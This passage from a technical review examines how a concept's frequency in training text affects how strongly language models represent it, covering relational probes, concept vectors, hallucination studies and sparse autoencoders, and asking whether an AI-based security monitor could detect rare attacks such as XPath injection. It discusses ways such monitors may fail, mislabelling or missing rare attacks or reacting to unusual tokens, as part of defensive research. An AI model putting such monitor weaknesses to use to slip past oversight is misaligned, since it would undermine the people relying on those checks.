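In the second study, the correlation with co-occurrence is still positive but much weaker, and the subject's frequency no longer has a detectable effect. Some of the disagreement must come from the methods. That study scored faithfulness rather than causality, ranked the values instead of using them directly, included relations such as first name to religion, and counted whole documents. Counting documents can't explain much, because document and sequence counts agreed almost perfectly in the first study. The choice of score could explain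 more. Still, the claim that co-occurrence matters, and not just how common the answer is, rests on one study so far.

In the newer study, Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor of faithfulness than raw counts, the "entity lens". They fed their model prompts of the form "[name] is known for", averaged the Jacobians over other subjects of the same type and applied the average to the subject's activation. They then checked how highly the model's eventual answer ranked. Although the entity lens contains no information about the relation being tested, its score correlated with faithfulness at 0.77, and the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.77 across seven models. They conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that the subject readily evokes the answer.

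Frequent pairing would produce that kind of association, but exclusive pairing might too. An obscure singer may appear in only 50 documents, all of which name her band. Some of the figures fit this idea. The share of a subject's documents that also mention the object correlated with faithfulness at 0.55 when pooled over each relation, somewhat more than the raw co-occurrence count did. These figures are exploratory, drawn from about ten measures without correction for multiple comparisons. If exclusive pairing matters, a lesser-known attack could be better represented than its count suggests. For example, few people write about XPath injection, but those who do almost always mention XML and queries.

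The clearest evidence that frequency matters comes from a small test that keeps the relation fixed. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries for which their model correctly named both the capital and the largest city. Nine were in the original collection, and the 13 they added are rarer in text. The LRE for capitals was right for seven of the nine and five of the 13, and the LRE for largest cities scored the same. Errors on the rarer countries included repeating the country's name and giving Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast. The model knew the answers for both groups, and the number of possible answers was the same, so differences in knowledge or in the number of options can't explain the gap. But chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the common countries about 8% of the time.

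### Predicting training counts from representations

Merullo and colleagues built an estimator that infers training counts from a model's representations, so its errors indicate how closely the two are related.

A random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees, predicted how many times a fact's object occurs in the training text, or how many times its subject and object occur together. Its inputs for each fact were the probability that the model gives the correct answer, the model's accuracy on the prompt, the faithfulness and causality scores, the strict version of causality, and the probability that the LRE gives the correct answer. The forest was fitted 24 times, each time leaving out one relation and testing on it.

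On OLMo-7B, about 70% of the estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. Without the LRE scores, the average logarithmic error doubled, from the equivalent of a factor of 8 to a factor of about 67. Strict causality contributed the most. Shuffling it so that it no longer matched the facts reduced accuracy by about 15%, compared with 5% for faithfulness. So the quality of a linear representation contains information about frequency that a model's confidence in its answers doesn't.

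To apply the estimator to GPT-J, the researchers adjusted for the different amounts of text the two models trained on. Some of the resulting estimates are close and others are far off:

| Fact used | Object | Estimate | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Brazil's language is Portuguese | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Will Smith's mother is Caroline Bright | Caroline Bright | 59 | 48 |
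| Arcturus is in Boötes | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |

The estimate for Boötes is 346 times too high. Arcturus is one of the brightest stars in the sky, so GPT-J may well clearly represent the fact that it is in Boötes. The estimator was trained mostly on other kinds of relation, so it could not distinguish a clearly represented constellation from a clearly represented country.

Co-occurrence was harder to estimate. On GPT-J, 76% of the estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 57% for always guessing the average. On OLMo, the figures were 68% and 67%, so the estimator added practically nothing. Co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality, at 0.82, but that correlation was between averages over whole relations. The estimates were probably weaker because averages hide the scatter between individual facts. Capitals could be more linear than chief executives on average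 even if the count for one particular capital is a poor guide to how well the model represents it. An argument about two particular attacks depends on the connection between individual concepts, which is less certain.

### Absent, or only hard to find?

Merullo and colleagues found only two relations with accuracy far above causality, one between stars and their constellations and the other between products and their makers. The star relation had 84% accuracy but only 44% causality in OLMo-7B. Both relations are low in frequency. They may lack linear structure, or an LRE may fail to find it.

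Astronomers name many stars after their constellation, so "rho01 Cnc" is a star in Cancer. A model that has learned the abbreviations can infer the constellation from the name without having learned anything about that star, which would explain high accuracy on stars that are mentioned very rarely. But when Rohweder and colleagues applied their lens to "rho01 Cnc", it returned "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. The model can still answer correctly when the prompt is about constellations. An LRE, however, starts from the activation for the name, and if that activation mostly represents machine tools, it gives the LRE little information about the constellation. The star exception may therefore be due more to misleading names than to the form in which models store rare facts.

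GPT-J seems to store facts about who runs some companies without the kind of linear structure that an LRE can capture. It correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness at any layer. Ambiguous names can't explain this result. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the set of possible names is too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

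An LRE is crude, though, because it averages slopes at just eight points. Several groups have found more linear structure by training a map on more data. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to reproduce the model's probabilities for a short list of answers, such as "past", "present" and "future" for the tense of a sentence, from the activation for the sentence alone. The probe found linear structure that LREs had missed. For tense, it matched the model's probabilities almost exactly in Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters but clearly less well in Gemma 2 with 2 billion, so linearity depends on the model as well as the concept. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained probes on many subjects per relation and used them to rank answers for subjects outside their training data. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal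 rank was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

More training data can also make structure appear where there is none, because a flexible map can memorise its examples. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) trained linear decoders for many relations together. On the original 47 relations, these did much better than eight-example LREs, which gave the correct object only 41% of the time on average. In a larger set of 79 relations, the trained decoders were right 42% of the time on subjects outside the training data, a real but modest gain over the 30% achieved by always guessing the most common answer.

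Christ and colleagues also found that a decoder fitted to one relation often works on another. They conclude that the decoders pick out broad properties, such as the country associated with a thing, instead of individual relations. Rohweder and colleagues found similar evidence when they combined the constant *b* for capitals with the matrix *W* for largest cities. The combined decoder still produced 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the LRE fitted to capitals. If models organise facts this way in general, how often a single relation appears in training may matter less than how often related ones do. A model might then represent what XPath injection targets fairly well because it was trained on so much text about what other injection attacks target.

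The causality test has another weakness, which could affect rare subjects in particular. It edits the activation only at the last token of a name, so later layers can still use information about the original subject from the earlier tokens. Hernandez and colleagues found that even replacing the whole activation with that of another subject, such as Cat Stevens for Miles Davis, stops working in the later layers, probably for this reason. Rare names usually split into more tokens, so more of the original information remains after the edit. Some edits on rare subjects may therefore fail because the name is long, even when the relation is represented linearly.

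A fairer test would stay within one relation and compare frequent and rare subjects with names of similar length. It would use only facts the model answers correctly and names it connects with the right entity. The researcher would fit an LRE and a trained probe to each group, using the same number of examples, and score both on new subjects. If the probe did equally well on both groups but the LRE did worse on the rare one, the linear structure would be present for the rare subjects but harder to find. If both did worse on the rare subjects, the model would probably be recalling those facts in some other way. Capital cities provide too few examples for this test, since there are only about 200 countries, but the original collection has more than 800 landmarks.

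## Measuring how strongly a concept is encoded, and explaining the gap

LREs describe facts that link two names, but XPath injection is a single concept. Testing whether a model encodes it more weakly than SQL injection requires a measure that works on one concept at a time. The simplest candidate is a concept vector.

### Concept vectors

To build one, the researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about XPath injection" and records the activation at the last token in one of the middle layers. The same prompt with a hundred or so unrelated words in place of the concept gives a baseline, the average of those activations. Subtracting the baseline removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information:

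*c*(X) = *h*(X) − average of *h*(*w*) over the baseline words *w*

Here *h*(X) is the activation for concept X, and *c*(X) is its concept vector. The norm (length) of this vector is one measure of how strongly the model encodes the concept. A researcher could sort a few hundred concepts into frequency bands (100 to 1,000 mentions, 1,000 to 10,000 and so on) and compare the average norm in each. Longer vectors in the higher bands would support the claim that models encode frequent concepts more strongly.

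A frequent concept can look stronger or weaker than a rare one depending on whether the researcher measures the length of the raw activation or of the concept vector. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the baseline is (10, 0). A frequent concept has the activation (12, 3), with a length of 12.4, and subtracting the baseline gives the concept vector (2, 3), with a length of 3.6. A rare concept has the activation (6, 0), with a length of 6, and its concept vector is (−4, 0), with a length of 4. The frequent concept therefore looks about twice as strong by raw activation but slightly weaker by concept vector. The rare concept's vector also points directly opposite the baseline, so it shows that the activation is smaller than usual but not which concept caused it.

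Separability avoids some of this. The researcher takes new passages, some about the concept and some not, and scores each one by projecting its activation onto the direction of the concept vector. Separability is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, this ratio determines the AUROC. A concept with a gap of 4 and a spread of 4 has an AUROC of 0.76. A concept with a gap of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.998, so a probe would detect it almost perfectly even though its vector is shorter.

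Some evidence suggests that a vector's norm is a poor guide to its effect inside a model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests on Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, with concept vectors for 500 words such as "bread" and "justice". The researchers added each vector to the model's activations partway through its layers and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. The researchers ruled out the vectors' norms as an explanation. Direction mattered more, and a vector's position along a single direction accounted for 31% of the variation in how often the model detected it.

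The study includes a measure that could be used to compare concepts across frequency bands, though it did not compare frequent and rare concepts itself. The researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let the model finish the sentence by naming the concept. How often the model names the right concept shows whether the vector contains enough information to identify it, which the vector's norm does not show. Noticing an injected vector is still different from encoding a concept well.

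### Popularity, norm and wrong answers

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) connect popularity, norm and hallucination (a model's confident false statements) in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They asked LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, 12,293 factual questions, and it answered 3,506 correctly. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the name in the question. They measured this by blocking information flow from the name to the end of the prompt and checking how much the model's predictions changed.

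They called an error an associated hallucination if blocking the name changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. For example, a model might name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because so much text mentions the two together. They called the rest unassociated hallucinations, such as guessing "Portland" as the birthplace of someone who rarely appears in the training text. There were 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

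The activations for the names had about the same norm in associated hallucinations as in correct answers. In unassociated ones they were shorter, by about 5% in the middle layers. Cheang and colleagues also grouped the subjects by Wikipedia page views:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
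| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The study compares activation norms between types of answer, not between bands of popularity, so it doesn't show that popular subjects have larger norms or that larger norms are why the model gets them right. For the link between popularity and norm, it relies on earlier work by Kang and colleagues, who found that things a model sees more often in training tend to produce larger norms. The 5% difference in norm is also small next to the difference between 5% and 52% correct. Larger norms are probably a by-product of whatever makes popular subjects easier, and not much of a cause.

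Wrong answers also tend to be harder to detect at higher popularity, because more of them are associated hallucinations. These make up 29% of wrong answers in the highest popularity band, compared with about 1% in the lowest. A probe on the model's last-layer activations distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but managed only 0.69 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Similarly, a security monitor might react strongly to text it associates with SQL injection, whether or not the text is an attack.

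A detector that used only page views reached an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated hallucinations, not far below the 0.91 of a probe on the activation for the subject's name. In a second model, Mistral-7B, page views did slightly better than the probe, at 0.84 against 0.81. The probe may have learned little more than how to tell famous subjects from obscure ones.

### When a probe detects rarity

Something similar could happen to anyone who trains a probe on a rare concept, because models encode rarity itself. Before its first layer, a model looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token. In a wide range of open models, one direction in the embeddings closely tracks the logarithm of a token's frequency. This is unsurprising, since a model that predicts text has to produce common tokens more often than rare ones, and training adjusts a rare token's embedding far less often.

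Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell passages about XPath injection from ordinary web traffic. The XPath passages contain many more unusual tokens, so the probe could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting unusual tokens. It would then flag a harmless question about an obscure chemical. The same flaw would bias a comparison between frequency bands by making rare concepts look easier to separate from the baseline than they are, because their rarity alone would set them apart.

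The embeddings are probably not the only source of this signal. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, switched off neurons one at a time in a late layer of two older open models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and measured how much each one affected the prediction. For common tokens, influence fell smoothly from the most important neuron to the least, but for rare tokens the top 15 to 20 neurons had more influence than that curve would predict. A probe could pick up that extra activity. Liu describes the result as correlational. It is also hard to tell how rare a token must be to show this effect, because the paper defines "rare" both as the less frequent half of a sample of tokens and as tokens that occur fewer than 100 times.

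Cheang and colleagues' data contain another such signal. They compared activations at the last token of the prompt, late in the model. Activations for unassociated hallucinations stayed fairly similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). For correct answers and associated hallucinations, the average fell to about 0.2. So when a model has little to recall, its activations are similar whatever the subject, and a probe can learn the pattern they share.

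One remedy is to remove the rarity direction and repeat the measurement. If *r* is that direction, with length one, the corrected concept vector is

*c*′ = *c* − (*c*·*r*)*r*

The correction shortens a concept vector of length 5 with a component of 4 along *r* to √(25 − 16) = 3, and leaves a vector with no component along *r* at length 5. But it can also remove real information if the concept shares a direction with rarity, and it misses any effect of rarity in other directions.

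Better controls would require a probe for XPath injection to reject harmless passages about XPath and equally obscure XML tools. It also helps to test probes for attacks whose names consist of common words, such as "pass the hash", a specialised technique for logging in with a stolen scrambled password. If a probe works for attacks like this, it must be responding to more than unusual tokens.

### Signal and interference

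*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on superposition, for why a model would encode rare concepts more weakly. Concepts overlap with one another, and the typical overlap in *N* dimensions, about 1/√*N*, sets an interference floor. The model recalls a concept when its signal is above that floor. More frequent concepts have stronger signals, and larger models have lower floors.

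A worked case shows how the pieces fit. Let *N* = 10,000, so the floor is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Give the commonest concept a signal of 1, and suppose that signal is the square root of relative frequency:

| Frequency relative to the commonest concept | Signal | Against a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | far above |
| 1/100 | 0.1 | above |
| 1/10,000 | 0.01 | at the floor |
| 1/40,000 | 0.005 | below |

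Quadrupling *N* to 40,000 halves the floor to 0.005, which is just low enough to include the last concept. A model with four times as many dimensions can therefore represent concepts that are four times rarer.

The square root is only an assumption for this example. Smith and colleagues let the signal be any power of frequency, and in their reference case it is proportional to frequency. With a proportional signal, the limit at *N* = 10,000 is a concept only 100 times rarer than the most common one, and quadrupling *N* extends the limit only to concepts twice as rare. The floor is also rough, because it describes the overlap with a single other concept. With 25 other concepts active at full strength, the interference would typically be √25 = 5 times as large. The floor would then be 0.05, which under the square-root rule equals the signal of a concept 400 times rarer than the most common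 one.

Adding dimensions also takes many more parameters. Smith and colleagues cite measurements in which a model's parameter count grows as the width of its activations to the power 2.52. If *N* is that width, quadrupling it takes about 33 times as many parameters. Depth probably adds some capacity, so this may overstate the increase needed.

To test the account, they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Models often invent references, and it is easy to check whether a reference exists. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service called SourceVerify checked 8,913 references. Each reference's quality score combined its accuracy with its relevance to the topic. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, but the other authors checked it against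 human judgements. It missed 11% of the real references and never passed a fake one.

The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues fitted this equation:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀*P* + 0.46 log₁₀*S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the size of the coefficients), and *S* is the number of works on the topic. σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The equation accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points.

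The coefficients allow a direct comparison of the two influences. Making a topic ten times rarer lowers the sum inside the brackets by 0.46, and halving the size of the model lowers it by 0.45. So on this fit a tenfold difference in frequency costs about as much as using a model half the size. Putting some values into the equation gives these predictions, with each gap calculated before rounding:

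| Model size | Topic with 1,000,000 works | Topic with 100 works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The gap is small at 8 billion parameters because the model does badly on both topics. It would shrink again in a much larger model that did well on both. A researcher who tests only one model and finds no frequency effect may have picked a model that is too small or too large to show it.

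Models would have to be much larger to score highly on very rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are extrapolations far beyond the sizes of the models they fitted the curve to.

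A second result fits the idea that the minimum frequency needed to learn a concept falls as models grow. Among references that the models got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, larger ones tended to recall less-cited papers (Spearman correlation −0.79). The thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for LREs were also lower in the larger of the two OLMo models.

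When the signal is too weak, a model may produce something common instead. The smallest Llama model gave nine references for political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3-8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

The data fit Smith and colleagues' signal-to-noise account but don't rule out others. They did not measure signal or interference inside any model. Other accounts of memory, such as one in which each repetition makes a fact more likely to be remembered, could also produce a rising curve that levels off. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid partly because it keeps predictions between 0 and 1. In their derivation, the relation between topic frequency and recall does not depend on the power that turns frequency into signal, so comparing topics can't show whether signal grows with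 the square root of frequency, in proportion to it, or in some other way.

The frequency measure is indirect as well. A topic with more published works has more text about it, but also more famous papers for a model to choose from when it can pick any ten. That could raise the score even if the model encoded each paper no more strongly. The 384 combinations of 24 topics and 16 models are also not independent, so the fit understates the uncertainty.

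### Competition during training

The signal-to-noise account describes a finished model. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how rare material comes to be less well represented during training. They trained small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, some common and some rare. Each task depended on several input features of decreasing importance, and the network's width limited how many features it could keep in total. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task.

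Take just two tasks, which make up 92% and 8% of the data, and let the importance of successive features fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16:

| Feature | Utility |
|---|---|
| Common task, first feature | 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 |
| Common task, second feature | 0.92 × 1/4 = 0.23 |
| Common task, third feature | 0.92 × 1/9 = 0.10 |
| Rare task, first feature | 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 |
| Common task, fourth feature | 0.92 × 1/16 = 0.06 |

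A network with room for three features spends all of them on the common task. It keeps a fine detail of that task and ignores the most important feature of the rare one. The network could easily learn the rare task if it trained on nothing else, but more of the same mixture won't help. In the experiments, training up to ten times longer didn't improve the loss. A fourth slot does help, because the best remaining feature is then the rare task's first. (The number of entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary poses a similar problem of limited room.)

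Width also affects whether a network retains what it learns. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplied the missing examples all at once so that the overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each burst but lost it before the next, because updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept enough to build on, partly because they soon handled the common tasks almost perfectly. Their remaining errors on those tasks produced only small updates, which overwrote little of what they had learned about the rare task.

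They then ran a similar experiment on language models, so this is some of the most direct evidence for the first link. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of two invented tasks, a comparison and a type of addition, using randomly chosen tokens. The rarest examples appeared about once every 40 million tokens. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. In models with 1 billion parameters, the internal features needed for each task also appeared faster and more clearly when the task was more frequent. Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, while Merullo and colleagues could only observe existing ones, other differences between common and rare topics can't explain the result.

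Models also did worse when the examples came in larger bursts with longer gaps between them, even though the total number was the same. If this holds for ordinary text, 40 mentions of XPath injection in one tutorial may teach a model less than 40 mentions spread over many documents. This is another reason to count documents as well as mentions.

Still, the invented tasks use tokens that mean nothing outside the task, so a model can't learn part of them from something more common. XPath injection shares most of its structure with SQL injection, so this competition should affect it less than its own frequency implies. Huang and colleagues also did not test models as large as today's leading ones, which have more room for rare material.

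### A bias towards the frequent answer

Before a model learns the right way to answer a question, it may pick the answer mentioned more often in its training text. Chan and colleagues counted mentions of countries in OLMo-2's training text and used the counts to study questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is larger, but France is mentioned about 212 million times and Brazil about 67 million, so a model that picks the more frequently mentioned country gets this wrong.

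They trained small models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a varying share of worked comparisons, and saved copies during training. For each copy, they fitted a regression to predict the model's choices from the two countries' frequencies, the order in which the question named them, and their true sizes. Frequency predicted the choices best at first. The models then went through a phase of favouring the country in a certain position, such as first. The true sizes became the best predictor only later, and only when worked comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training text. At 1%, the models skipped the position phase.

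Choosing the more frequently mentioned country is a reasonable strategy when the task asks for the larger value, since larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). But the models also seem to favour frequent names when the task asks for the smaller value, even though this usually gives the wrong answer. In OLMo-2 with 32 billion parameters, after the first 9 billion tokens of training, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value.

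To test whether uneven frequencies cause this, Chan and colleagues trained models on text that mentioned all the countries about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the worked comparisons were balanced too. The models also learned the correct method sooner. Balancing the text meant choosing different passages, for instance fewer about American politics, so the change in subject matter might explain some of the difference.

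With ordinary, unbalanced text, the bias never quite disappeared. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was also the more frequent one. Among larger models trained on natural text, the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 learned to compare the countries' areas, but the 1-billion and 7-billion versions never did.

A monitor that has to name the attack it detects could show the same bias and label XPath injection as SQL injection. It would still catch the attack if any injection label raises an alert, but the mistake could leave the weakness open if the label decides which team or automatic fix handles the attack.

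### One fact, two starting points

Frequency can also affect whether a model recognises a fact, depending on which entity is named first. He and colleagues tested this with relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but a model may accept one statement and reject the other. OLMo2-13B, for example, accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

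The main results come from OLMo2-32B. Each pair joined someone with at least 100,000 mentions to someone less frequent, and the model had to answer yes or no:

| Relation | Mentions of the rarer person | Recognised, frequent name first | Recognised, rare name first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | under 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Spouse | 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Sibling | under 1,000 | 78.6% | 67.5% |
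| Sibling | 10,000 to 100,000 | 84.3% | 83.6% |

The gap shrinks as the rarer person is mentioned more often, and it was not significant when both people had at least 100,000 mentions. It also doesn't appear for every type of fact. For places that share a border, the model recognised about 14% of the facts in either direction when one place was very rare.

Both questions contain the same two names and state the same fact, so the difficulty of the fact can't explain the gap, as it could if the questions covered different facts. But the scores cover only true facts, so a model that is more likely to answer yes whenever a question begins with a famous name would produce the same result.

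He and colleagues suspect the cause is that people tend to put the famous person first when they write, as in "Diego Maradona has a brother, Raul", so the model has seen the fact mostly in that order. They did not check the order of the names in the training text.

A monitor mainly needs to get from a description to a concept. The name "XPath injection" is rare, but a description of the attack consists mostly of frequent ideas. The results suggest that a model may connect the two more reliably when the description comes first, as in "Is inserting untrusted input into a query over XML data called XPath injection?", than when the question begins with the name. However, He and colleagues tested names of people and places, not attacks, and the model only had to confirm a pair it was given. Producing a rare name from a description is harder, because the model has to rank it above every more familiar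 name.

A prompted monitor may not need an attack's name if its instructions describe the attack. Putting the description before the name is an easy precaution, and running the monitor with both orders would show whether the order matters.

### Rare words and common rules

Low frequency does not always mean poor performance. Language models' grammatical judgements, for example, tend to stay accurate when a sentence contains low-frequency words. Few people write about theodolites, the instruments that surveyors use to measure angles, but a model can still distinguish the correct "the theodolites on the shelf are dusty" from the incorrect "the theodolites on the shelf is dusty". Its training data contains an enormous number of sentences about other things in which plural subjects take plural verbs. The model only has to identify "theodolites" as plural, and the final "s" is a strong clue.

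Huang and colleagues' experiment with invented tasks shows the same thing. They kept half of the possible token pairs out of training and tested the models on those pairs. When a task was frequent enough and the model was large enough, the model was accurate even on the pairs left out, so it needed frequent training on the task but not on each example.

The effect of pretraining frequency depends on what a question requires. Listing papers about rural school dropout requires particular facts, which a model can't work out from a general rule. Recognising XPath injection probably falls between recalling facts and applying a general rule, because a model could apply what it knows about injection in general to a query language it has rarely seen. Telling an attack from an unusual but legitimate XPath query takes more knowledge of XPath itself, so low frequency is most likely to cause mistakes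 there, including false alarms.

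## Looking for rare concepts with sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

A probe or a concept vector can only measure a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the Jacobian lens instead produce a list of what they detect in an activation. A concept's frequency also affects what these tools detect, so a rare concept can be missing from the list even when the model represents it well. If XPath injection never appears in the list, that alone doesn't show that the model fails to represent it, so it isn't enough to support the first link, from frequency to representation.

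### What an SAE's training rewards

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation *x* and gives each dictionary entry *i* a strength:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ·*x* + *c*ᵢ)

Training sets the weights *e*ᵢ and the constant *c*ᵢ. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the entries' directions *d*ᵢ, each of length one, in proportion to their strengths:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

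The training process minimises the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from only a few entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, out of as many as 34 million.

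An entry lowers the loss only on tokens where its concept is present, so its effect on the average loss depends on how often the concept occurs. Suppose each occurrence of a concept adds 1 to the loss without an entry and 0.1 with one. If the concept occurs once per 1,000 tokens, the entry lowers the average loss per token by 0.0009. If it occurs once per 10 million tokens, the reduction is 10,000 times smaller.

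Refining a common concept slightly can save more than giving a rare concept its first entry. If a second entry for the common concept saves just 0.01 per occurrence, its total saving is still over 100 times that of the rare concept's entry. Huang and colleagues' narrow networks showed the same tradeoff between common and rare tasks.

### From frequencies to a power law

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned this reasoning into a model of how SAEs improve with size. In its simplest version, a feature is either present or absent, and feature *i* is present in a share *p*ᵢ of activations. When the feature is present, the loss is 1 if the dictionary has no entry for it and λ if it does, so adding the entry lowers the average loss by *p*ᵢ(1 − λ). The best dictionary with *N* entries therefore covers the *N*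 most frequent features, and a larger one adds features in order of frequency.

Now suppose the frequencies follow a power law, *p*ᵢ = *Ci*^−(1+α), where *C* is a constant and α is positive. The avoidable loss comes from all the features after number *N*:

(1 − λ)(*p*_{*N*+1} + *p*_{*N*+2} + …) ≈ (1 − λ)*C* ∫_*N*^∞ *i*^−(1+α) d*i* = (1 − λ)(*C*/α)*N*^−α

This is a power law in *N*. The total loss also includes a fixed penalty of λ for every feature present, whatever the dictionary. With α = 0.5, a dictionary four times as large halves the avoidable loss, and the rarest feature it covers is 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer. The simplest form of Zipf's law, with frequencies proportional to 1/*i*, corresponds to α = 0. The integral then diverges, but the ordering still holds, and covering a concept ten times rarer requires a dictionary ten times as large.

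The model assumes that each entry represents a single feature and that features never overlap. Michaud and colleagues note that real SAEs violate both assumptions. The model also treats all features as equally harmful to miss, but a rare concept that changes activations a lot could get an entry before a more frequent one that changes them less.

Some features are also not simply present or absent. The days of the week, for example, seem to lie around a loop in some models' activations. An SAE can cover such a shape, called a feature manifold, with one entry or with dozens that each cover a smaller piece. Let the loss on feature *i* be *n*ᵢ^−β when it has *n*ᵢ entries. In the best allocation, one more entry would reduce the total loss by the same amount whichever feature received it, which makes *n*ᵢ proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

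When β is smaller than α, this falls so steeply that a few common features take up a fixed share of the dictionary, however large it becomes. The number of features with at least one entry grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large covers only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million covered only 3 million features.

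Whether this happens in real models is unknown, because it depends on the true feature frequencies and the shapes of the manifolds. In small tests where points on a manifold also varied in their distance from its centre, the SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra entries. If real manifolds vary in the same way, they may take few entries away from rare features.

### Measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet

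The best-known evidence that SAEs miss rare concepts comes from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name and took the five most active entries at the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each entry from the passages that activated it, and a human judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

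They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually had none. The chance of finding a feature rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of frequency, with a similar threshold in all four categories.

The threshold also depended on how many dictionary entries were in use. The researchers called an entry dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the smallest dictionary 2% of entries were dead, in the middle one 35% and in the largest 65%, which left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live entries. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once per 12 million tokens.

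Extending this rule gives the often-repeated estimate that a concept seen once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries. Such a concept would occur about 2,000 times in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, which is close to Merullo and colleagues' thresholds for factual relations. The comparison is loose, but a model could plausibly represent a concept that has no feature in a dictionary of tens of millions of entries.

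By the same rule, a concept would need about 170,000 mentions in a corpus that size to get its own feature in the largest of the three dictionaries. Only about 5% of the entities that He and colleagues counted in Dolma are mentioned more than 100,000 times, so most would lack one.

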